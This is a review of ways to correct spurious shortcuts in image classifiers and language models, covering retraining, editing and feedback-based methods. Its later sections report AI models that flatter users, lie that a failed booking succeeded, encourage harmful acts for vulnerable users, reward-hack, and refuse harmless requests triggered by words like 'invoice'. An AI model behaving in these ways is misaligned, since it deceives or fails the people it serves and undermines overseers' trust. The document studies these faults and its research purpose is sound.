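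The first model has to stop training early, because a large network eventually fits all its training data and leaves no errors to list. The method also needs those early errors to be mostly counterexamples. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes this as an assumption that the first model starts out with low worst-group accuracy. In the UrbanCars experiment, one more pass through the data changed which cue the errors revealed.

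Mislabelled examples also end up on the list. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 cow and camel photographs have the wrong label, and the first model always follows the background. The list will contain 490 correctly labelled counterexamples and 190 mislabelled photographs with ordinary backgrounds, such as a cow on grass labelled "camel", which the model calls a cow. So 28% of the list is mislabelled. Counting each listed photograph 19 times would balance the set if every label were right, but here it raises the mislabelled photographs' share of the total weight from 2% to 16%. The wrong labels on the list contradict both the animal's shape and the background, so training on them makes the second model rely less on both.

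Reported results for Just Train Twice vary widely. LaBonte and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training balanced by class. On MultiNLI, the method did slightly worse than that baseline. In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) report only 63.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 57.9% for standard training. The method's success therefore seems to depend heavily on how a team sets it up. Teams also usually choose the settings using validation data labelled for the cue, so the method doesn't entirely remove the need for those labels. The extra weight can also stop mattering if the second model trains until it fits all the training data.

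A developer could use a deployed model's failures in place of the first model's errors. Training would not need to stop early, because the deployed model makes these mistakes on examples it has never seen. The failures can still include mislabeled examples, and ordinary photographs that the model got wrong because they were dark or blurred.

### Refitting the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the animal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on versions of the Waterbirds dataset and then evaluating them on the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

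| Training pictures whose background matches the bird | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.6% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background recognised the birds well once the background was removed. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helped these networks. In another test, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top as the cue and a harder image at the bottom as the core feature. When the cue matched the label in every training picture, the networks got every example in the worst group wrong. But a simple classifier trained on their internal features could still tell two digits apart, or a coat from a dress, in the bottom image. For cars and trucks, this worked well when 1% or 5% of the training pictures broke the correlation.

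If the network already represents the core feature, a developer may only need to change how much the last layer relies on it. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Set aside examples that the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from every combination of class and cue.
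3. Run them through the network and record the features $z_i$ that reach the last layer.
4. Fit new last-layer weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to those features, with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(w^\top z_i + b,\; y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

In the balanced set, the background is misleading as often as it is helpful, so relying on it no longer reduces the average loss. The refit takes little computing power, but the developer has to know the cue and label it in the held-out examples. The smallest group also limits the size of the set. If only 20 photographs show cows on sand, the developer can use only 20 from each of the four groups.

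#### Using fewer labels

LaBonte and colleagues studied how much of this labelling is necessary. They first tried balancing the held-out examples by class alone, which requires no knowledge of the cue. They then developed a method called SELF, which selects examples on which the fully trained network disagrees with a version from early in training. Only these examples need labels, and the developer fine-tunes the last layer on them.

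The two versions probably agree on most aligned examples, because the cue and the core feature both indicate the right answer. If one version relies on the cue more than the other, they should disagree mainly where the cue is misleading. This helps after deployment because a developer can find disagreements among new photographs before anyone has checked the answers.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets. CelebA is the hair-colour task. The CivilComments task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious cue is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

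| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced by class | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer, balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer, disagreements (SELF) | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Last layer, balanced by class and cue | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

SELF performed nearly as well as the fully balanced method with labels for less than 3% of the held-out examples, sometimes as few as 20. It still used a small validation set, labeled for the cue, to choose its settings. Balancing by class alone worked less well on CelebA, where blond men are very rare.

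The Waterbirds scores may overstate how well all three last-layer methods work in practice. Half of each class in the held-out data has a misleading background, so balancing the classes also balances the backgrounds. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues point out that the held-out data also has 133 water birds on land, compared with 56 in the training set, so refitting on it gives the model extra counterexamples.

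LaBonte and colleagues also improved worst-group accuracy without new data. They split the training set in two, trained the network on one part and refitted its last layer on the other, balanced by class. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over training on the whole set, although both parts had the same shortage of counterexamples, and they could not explain the gain.

#### A test on skin cancer

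Medical images show the limits of refitting the last layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used skin photographs from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. To create malignant examples with patches, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing.

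| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The worst group improved by 21 points, but this isn't clear evidence that the model stopped using the patch. The training set had more than seven times as many benign cases as malignant ones, so refitting on equal numbers would make the model predict "malignant" more often, regardless of how much it relied on patches. That would also explain why accuracy on benign cases without a patch fell by 17 points.

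Patches still seemed to affect the model's predictions after the refit, because in both classes it was more accurate on images with a patch than on images without one. The patches on malignant images were all pasted and those on benign images were all real, so the model may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image activated individual units in the network. Some units responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and the refit switched off many of the patch units. But it kept some units that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Refitting the last layer cannot separate these two responses unless another unit responds to the patch alone and can cancel the patch's contribution. If a unit's output is $a + b$, where $a$ comes from the lesion and $b$ from the patch, a weight $w$ gives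 $wa + wb$, so lowering $w$ weakens both.

The paper illustrates this with a few examples and warns that such activation maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not apply to other datasets. Still, the result suggests that last-layer retraining works best when the network represents the cue and the core feature separately.

### Deleting the examples that drive the failures

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues remove training examples instead of adding them. Their method, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), estimates how each training example affects the network's accuracy on each group. Tanno and colleagues also scored examples for deletion, but they mainly tested their method on mislabeled data, whereas D3M is for cues that accompany correct labels.

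The method assumes that the training examples' effects roughly add up. Let $\tau(g)_i$ be the estimated effect of training example $i$ on the model's average score for the right answer in group $g$. It is positive if the example helps the group and negative if it hurts. The developer then combines the effects, giving more weight to groups with a high loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

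The developer deletes every example with a negative $A_i$ and trains a new model on the rest.

For the cow and camel classifier, suppose the loss is 2 on each group with a misleading background and 0.1 on each of the others. Each misleading group then gets 43.5% of the weight and each ordinary group 6.5%. If a photograph of a camel on sand has an effect of +0.02 on other camels on sand and −0.01 on cows on sand, its total is

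$$0.065 \times 0.02 - 0.435 \times 0.01 \approx -0.003$$

The developer would delete it, although its label is correct and it helps with ordinary camels.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues compared D3M with other methods on four tasks. In one, a network had to tell young faces from old ones after training on data with too many old men and young women. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CelebA, age | CelebA, hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
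|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| D3M without labels for the cue | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

On the age task, D3M did better than balancing the groups while deleting 2.4 times fewer examples.

The version without labels for the cue looks for validation examples whose answers depend on unusual parts of the training data, and treats these as a separate group. This worked well on all four tasks, but it cannot work in every case because it needs the failures to form a coherent group. If the groups can be anything, any model that makes mistakes has a worst-group accuracy of zero, because a group could contain only its mistakes.

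D3M also takes a lot of computation. The team averaged its estimates over 100 trials, each with a newly trained network. Deletion can't supply missing counterexamples, either. If every cow in the training set stood on grass and every camel on sand, the background would predict the label perfectly no matter how many photographs the developer deleted.

### Editing the network

An edit changes selected parameters without another round of ordinary training. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) edit a network so that it processes a picture containing the spurious cue like a copy with the cue removed.

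A layer multiplies its input $k$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If $k^*$ is the input that comes from the picture with the cue, the edit is

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

where $C$ summarises the inputs the layer normally receives, and the method chooses $\Lambda$ to bring the layer's output as close as possible to its output for the cleaned copy. For any other input $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k^{*\top} C^{-1} k)$. This is zero when $k$ has nothing in common with $k^*$ by that measure, so the edit should leave unrelated pictures alone.

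The best layer to edit varies. The method therefore gradually changes the image containing the cue into the cleaned copy and measures how much each layer contributes to the change in the network's answer. It edits the layer that contributes most, then repeats the process until the network's answers for the two images nearly match or overall accuracy has fallen by a set amount.

The table compares this with fine-tuning on cleaned pictures. It shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on pictures with the cue than on pictures without it. A model that ignores the cue should score close to zero.

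| Correction | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Skin images (ISIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 10.4 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 pictures | 11.4 | 10.4 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 20 pictures | 10.7 | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| Editing with 1 picture | 1.9 | 4.2 | – |
| Editing with 10 pictures | – | – | 1.5 |
| Editing with 20 pictures | 0.1 | 2.1 | – |

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning only marginally reduced the reliance on the cue, but their figures are more mixed. The gap roughly doubled on CIFAR-10, stayed the same on ImageNet and more than halved on the skin images after fine-tuning on 20 pictures. Accuracy on skin images without the patch also fell, from 61.5% to 53.0%. Editing reduced the gap on all three datasets and left accuracy on skin images without the patch almost unchanged, at 61.0%.

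This is the most direct evidence that another update can beat fine-tuning on a few examples, but the test was narrow. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet gaps were measured only on the class that the cue accompanied in training, so they don't show whether the cue could still make the network mistake something else for that class. The method also needs a copy of at least one picture with the cue removed. For the skin images, the researchers covered each patch by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Removing a cue like gender from a photograph of a face would be harder.

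Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, go further and change a single weight. They treat the cue as if it were a class of its own:

1. Copy the network and retrain only the copy's last layer, so that it recognises the cue.
2. Score each connection by how strongly it responds to the cue, how much changing it would affect recognition of the cue, and how specific it is to the cue.
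3. Give the highest-scoring connection a new weight, calculated so that the copy can no longer use it to recognise the cue.
4. Make the same change in the original network.

The developer can also make a smaller edit that removes only part of the cue's influence. Hakemi and colleagues argue that this is useful because a cue isn't always harmful. A sea background, for instance, does make it more likely that a bird is a gull. They report results that match or beat leading methods, and the edit doesn't require examples labelled by both class and cue. But the developer must still know the cue well enough to train the copy. A single connection may also carry information about both the cue and the core feature, like the mixed units in the skin cancer network.

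Switching off more units does not guarantee success either. In work on SemanticLens (2025), a tool for identifying what a network's units respond to, removing 40 of 512 units left the model highly sensitive to artefacts in the images.

### A comparison with very little data

Most of these methods do well when researchers have hundreds of counterexamples. Delzer and Bender tested last-layer retraining and four other methods with far fewer. In most of their tests, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with a cue that matched the label 98% of the time in at least one class. Each rare group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation. They used each method to correct the same network.

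Besides last-layer retraining, they tested:

- **Group DRO**, which trains the whole network with more weight on whichever group has the highest loss.
- **P-ClArC**, which finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it from every image.
- **RR-ClArC**, which finds the same direction and fine-tunes the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
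- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)**, which uses an image generator to edit each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the right answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the edited picture joins the training data with its original label.

The table shows the average of the four groups' accuracies in some of the tests, with correct labels for the cue. In the even versions, the cue favours one answer in one class and the opposite answer in the other. In the uneven version, the cue is tied to only one class.

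| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (even) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark (even) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender (even) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint (even) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
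| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint (uneven) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine tests. It also retrains on failures, because the network gets each added picture wrong. But it generates these failures deliberately, and ideally each differs from an existing picture only in the cue. This avoids much of the ambiguity of failures logged in the field.

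However, the comparison probably favours CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert, and none of the other methods used such a teacher. Both researchers also helped develop CFKD. CFKD failed on the uneven cancer images, where its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not tell what was wrong with the edited pictures.

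Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender, to give every method the same data, refitted the layer on images from the original training set. In most cases that meant 32 images, which the network usually already classified perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. The method worked well on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network had initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. A developer should therefore save some counterexamples for the refit instead of using them all in the first round of training.

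Delzer and Bender also suggest that a simple feature, such as brightness, may be easier to separate from others in an earlier layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) therefore proposes a version of last-layer retraining that selects features from every layer.

### Choosing between corrected models

Many correction methods have settings that the developer must choose, such as which layer to change and how strongly. Developers usually produce many corrected models and keep the one with the best validation score. With only two validation images in each rare group, that choice depends partly on chance.

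A corrected model that gets half of all new counterexamples right has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four validation counterexamples right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their mistakes are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right. A model that gets 90% of new counterexamples right will still miss at least one of the four about 34% of the time, so the developer could easily choose a worse model over it.

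Wrong labels for the cue make this harder. Delzer and Bender obtained cue labels with SpRAy, which groups images by the parts the network used. It worked well for a bright or dark background but poorly for most other cues, and it produced no usable labels for gender. In the smiling task, only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy labeled as having a strong watermark actually had one.

With those labels, the version of RR-ClArC that scored best in validation had an average group accuracy of 57.0% on the test images, compared with 68.7% when the labels were correct. One of the other top 20 candidates would have done about as well as the best model with correct labels, but the wrong labels led the researchers to choose a worse one. On the follicles, validation scores based on SpRAy's labels predicted test performance so poorly that choosing a model by them was no better than choosing at random.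 The selected model did worse than the uncorrected network.

In the cow and camel example, suppose the validation set has two photographs labelled "cow on sand", but both actually show cows on grass. A model that still relies on the background gets both right, so it appears to have perfect accuracy on the group that matters most. A model that has switched to relying on shape can score no higher, and may score lower if one of the cows is half hidden.

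Methods with fewer settings are less prone to this problem because they give the developer fewer opportunities to pick a model that scored well by luck. Delzer and Bender think this is partly why Group DRO's results were so consistent. If a developer can check the cue by hand in only a few dozen images, it may be best to choose them from the validation set.

The table compares the main methods. "Group labels" are labels for both class and cue.

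| Method | Data needed | Knowledge of the cue needed | Best evidence | Known failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Original training data | Group labels in validation | Worst group on CelebA hair colour rose from 45.9% to 81.6% | Gives wrong labels extra weight; results vary with the first model |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out examples from every group | Group labels for those examples | Worst group on Waterbirds rose from 57.9% to 89.0% | Skin cancer model still responded to patches; little effect with 32 reused images |
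| SELF | Held-out examples, few of them labelled | Group labels in a small validation set | Nearly matched full last-layer retraining with under 3% of the class labels | Below full last-layer retraining on CelebA |
| D3M | Original training data and a validation set | Group labels in validation, or none in one version | Worst group on CelebA age rose from 56.7% to 75.6% | Cannot supply missing counterexamples; needs many trained networks |
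| Single-weight editing | Examples that show the cue | Must be able to train a copy to recognise it | Developers report results on a par with leading methods | The edited connection may also carry the core feature |
| Attribution-guided editing | One or more pictures with cleaned copies | Must be able to remove it from a picture | Gap on skin images fell from 26.0 to 1.5 points | Main tests covered only the class that the cue accompanied |
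| CFKD | Training data, an image generator and a teacher | Teacher must recognise the right class without relying on it | Best average in six of nine tests | No gain on one set of cancer images, for unknown reasons |

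## What happens when language models are corrected from feedback?

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings, because a question to a chat assistant can have many good answers, unlike a photograph of a cow, which has one correct label. Relying on ratings can make a shortcut harder to correct, because people may give high ratings to answers with the trait that the developer is trying to remove.

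OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. It first fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, the company rates the responses with a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

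Any trait that accompanies good ratings can become a cue. If thorough answers are usually long, a model may learn to write long answers that aren't thorough. If users are usually right, it may learn to agree with them even when they're wrong. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately produced it by fine-tuning models on conversations in which a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The models they went on to study also confirmed wrong answers.

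A developer could correct that fault by adding conversations in which the user is wrong and the model says so. Ratings may not supply this correction, because a user with a false belief may dislike the reply that corrects it. Suppose the total reward combines a main signal $q$ with the share of users $u$ who would give a thumbs-up:

$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,u$$

Suppose a reply correcting the user has $q = 0.8$ and $u = 0.5$, while a reply agreeing with the user has $q = 0.5$ and $u = 0.9$. If the weight $w$ on user ratings is 0.2, the correction gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.58. If the weight is 0.5, the agreeing reply gets the higher reward, 0.70 to 0.65. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because users prefer the wrong reply in exactly the cases where agreement is misleading.

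### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to excessive focus on short-term feedback.

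OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. The update did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. However, a model that gets better ratings by agreeing with people will also do well in a test based on their ratings, much as the grass rule does well on test photographs with the usual backgrounds. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the user results were positive.

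OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to focus more on users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

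This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also went back to an older model instead of retraining the faulty one, so the episode provides no evidence on whether further feedback would have corrected it.

### Users who reward harmful replies

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation to study the effect of training a language model on user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models. These users gave some replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings.

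The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence. In another scenario, it had to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then changed the therapy scenario so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, for example as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Average results can hide this behaviour, and the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training.

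The first of the team's two remedies was to mix general safety data into the training data in every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy worked. The safety data came from general collections, so they may have included few conversations like the ones in which users rewarded harm.

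The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from making them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter missed much of this steering. Removing the lies had not changed the ratings, so the model still benefited from not mentioning the error.

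The simulated users were designed to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. The researchers argue that even a small minority would be enough to cause harmful behaviour. They also found harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't specific to one small model.

### Refusals and contradictions triggered by wording

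Data that developers add to correct a model can create new shortcuts. For example, they may add harmful requests that the model should refuse, or false claims that it should contradict. If these examples share certain words or a certain format, the model may start refusing or contradicting any prompt that has those words or that format.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with a function called "purchaseVoucher" that would work like an existing one, "getInvoiceList". The model refused, calling the request extremely dangerous and probably illegal. The researchers attribute the refusal to financial words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

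They found this example with SURF, a program that searches for prompts that cause a particular fault. It combines features such as "asks about cars" or "is in Russian" into prompts, has a language model score the responses, and then focuses on the features that led to the worst responses. The table shows how many of the 75 prompts from each search caused a clear fault.

| Model | Refused a harmless request | Wrongly contradicted the user |
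|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% |

These figures measure how easily the program found faults, not how often users encounter them. But the faults typically recurred in tens of percent of responses when the team reworded the prompts and sampled many more responses, so they were not just unlucky single responses.

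The evidence that safety training caused the refusals is weaker. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly observe which features of a prompt triggered a fault in these commercial models. They also did not trace the refusals to training on harmful requests. A developer could test whether "invoice" is a trigger by replacing only that word and checking whether the model still refuses.

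The researchers could investigate further with Tülu 3 because its developer, Ai2, published its training data. About 11,000 examples in one dataset trained the model to question users' assumptions and be less sycophantic. In about 250 of these, the user asked when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

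To confirm the cause, the team trained new versions with different numbers of these examples. Removing false claims made the model less likely to reject true ones, and so did adding true claims with correct answers. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims. This is good evidence that counterexamples can correct a model's reliance on a cue that earlier corrections introduced, at least when the developer knows the cue and tests the same type of question.

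A few hundred examples can have such an effect because they may be almost the only ones with that format. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples trained it to answer that Ai2 had made it, yet it sometimes gave the same answer about other companies' models. The effect depends on the balance of answers within a format, not on the format's share of the whole dataset.

Single words can also be cues. Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formally worded requests by writing computer code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from one coding dataset.

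Rewarding correct answers does not necessarily stop a model from relying on a spurious cue. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, many questions used LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and most answers used a Python tool for algebra. The model had no access to this tool, so it sometimes made up the tool's output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions made the model try to use the tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. The problem persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematics answers.

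### Safety training that works mainly in chat

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it misbehave much more widely. For example, it may give dangerous advice or praise Nazis. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in November 2025 that it can also arise when a model learns reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The Anthropic team tried to correct such models with safety training on chat prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this eliminated the bad behaviour in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks rather than just answering questions. The model had apparently learned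 to behave well in situations that resembled its safety training.

The Anthropic team had more success with inoculation prompting. During the original training, they added an instruction allowing reward hacking. The model could then treat reward hacking as following instructions, which made it less likely to learn a general tendency to misbehave. The method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But when the team instead added the instruction to finished examples and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment remained, especially in agent tasks.

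#### Cues from the original training data

Dubiński and colleagues tested similar remedies on smaller examples of the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, either mixed or one after the other. They asked the resulting models eight general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

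| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary questions | Questions with code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing good conversations into the training data hid the problem from ordinary tests but left most of it in place. Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better. Only 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, but they all came from two of the eight questions, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

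The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would be unlikely to think of this test.

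Inoculation prompting can create a cue too, because the added instruction appears in every bad example. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. They then repeated the instruction while asking general questions unrelated to trivia. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if it had written them itself. This difference may help explain why the method worked better in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own answers.

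Including the reasoning behind each answer also seemed to help. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate was 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning and 6.3% when the team removed it from the same examples. An earlier version trained on answers written without reasoning had a rate of 18.4%, so most of the improvement remained after the reasoning text was removed.

These experiments used small fine-tuning runs rather than full reinforcement learning, and the researchers themselves put the bad behaviour into the data. The results show that a correction can fail in this way, but not how often corrections fail this way in commercial models.

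### Training a model to be consistent

Collecting ratings is expensive, so some developers instead use consistency training, which trains a model to give consistent answers. The model may answer the same question several times or in several formats, and the developer then trains it on the answers it selects or gives most consistently. Like a classifier that labels its own training photographs, a model trained this way may reinforce its existing mistakes.

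In one version, the developer targets a cue directly by training the model to give the same answer to a question with and without it. For sycophancy, one prompt might ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while the other adds that the user thinks it is 14. If the model answers the plain question well, this training should teach it to ignore the user's opinion.

Africa and Mani tested seven such methods on models that they had fine-tuned to have one of four faults. One fault was a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance tended to have ratings of 3 or 4, and the test data reversed this relationship. The table shows how often consistency training reduced each fault across all seven methods. It also gives the average change in percentage points for the two methods that compare prompts with and without a cue. One of these methods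 trains on the model's answers and the other on its internal signals.

| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Change, matching answers | Change, matching internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |
| Ambiance in reviews | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |

Sycophancy usually got worse. With the reviews, the fault decreased in half the runs, as it would by chance, and neither average change was statistically reliable. So the paper provides evidence that consistency training can entrench sycophancy, but not that it entrenches reliance on a cue like the mention of ambiance.

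Africa and Mani suggest that the result depends on how stable the fault is. Their sycophantic models nearly always responded with similar validation and praise, so selecting for consistency preserved that behaviour. Reward hacking took many forms, so it was less likely to survive selection. In other research, methods that remove a cue have reduced sycophancy because the models already gave good answers when the cue was absent. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even without the cue.

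A control experiment supports part of this explanation. Sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points) when the researchers trained models on a single answer of their own to each question, without selecting or revising it, but rose by 7.8 points when the models revised their answers first. Ordinary feedback training may partly protect against this increase. For Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models but had almost no effect on the versions already trained to follow instructions.

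The training also had a side effect that a test for the original fault would miss. Scores on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113.

### Blocking an unwanted trait during fine-tuning

The evidence for repair is more encouraging when developers can repeat the training that caused the fault. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, developed a method called GRASP that does not require the developer to know the unwanted trait:

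1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how the weights changed in each layer.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in each change, which is described by an output direction $u$ and an input direction $v$.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model, return to the original and repeat the fine-tuning. At each step, remove the part of the gradient $g$ that follows this pattern:

$$g' = g - \langle g,\, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

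The method relies on the unwanted trait being the same in every example while the task varies. For instance, all the examples of insecure code might share the same malicious intent but contain many kinds of security flaws. The pushes towards the trait then add up in one direction, while the pushes towards the task spread over many. If the task's push is spread evenly over 25 directions, blocking one direction removes at most a fifth of that push, since $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$.

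The researchers tested this on insecure code, bad medical advice and financial posts from Reddit that mostly leaned to the political right. They asked the model about unrelated topics to check whether the unwanted trait had spread. They also tested whether it had learned the intended task, even though that task was harmful in the first two cases.

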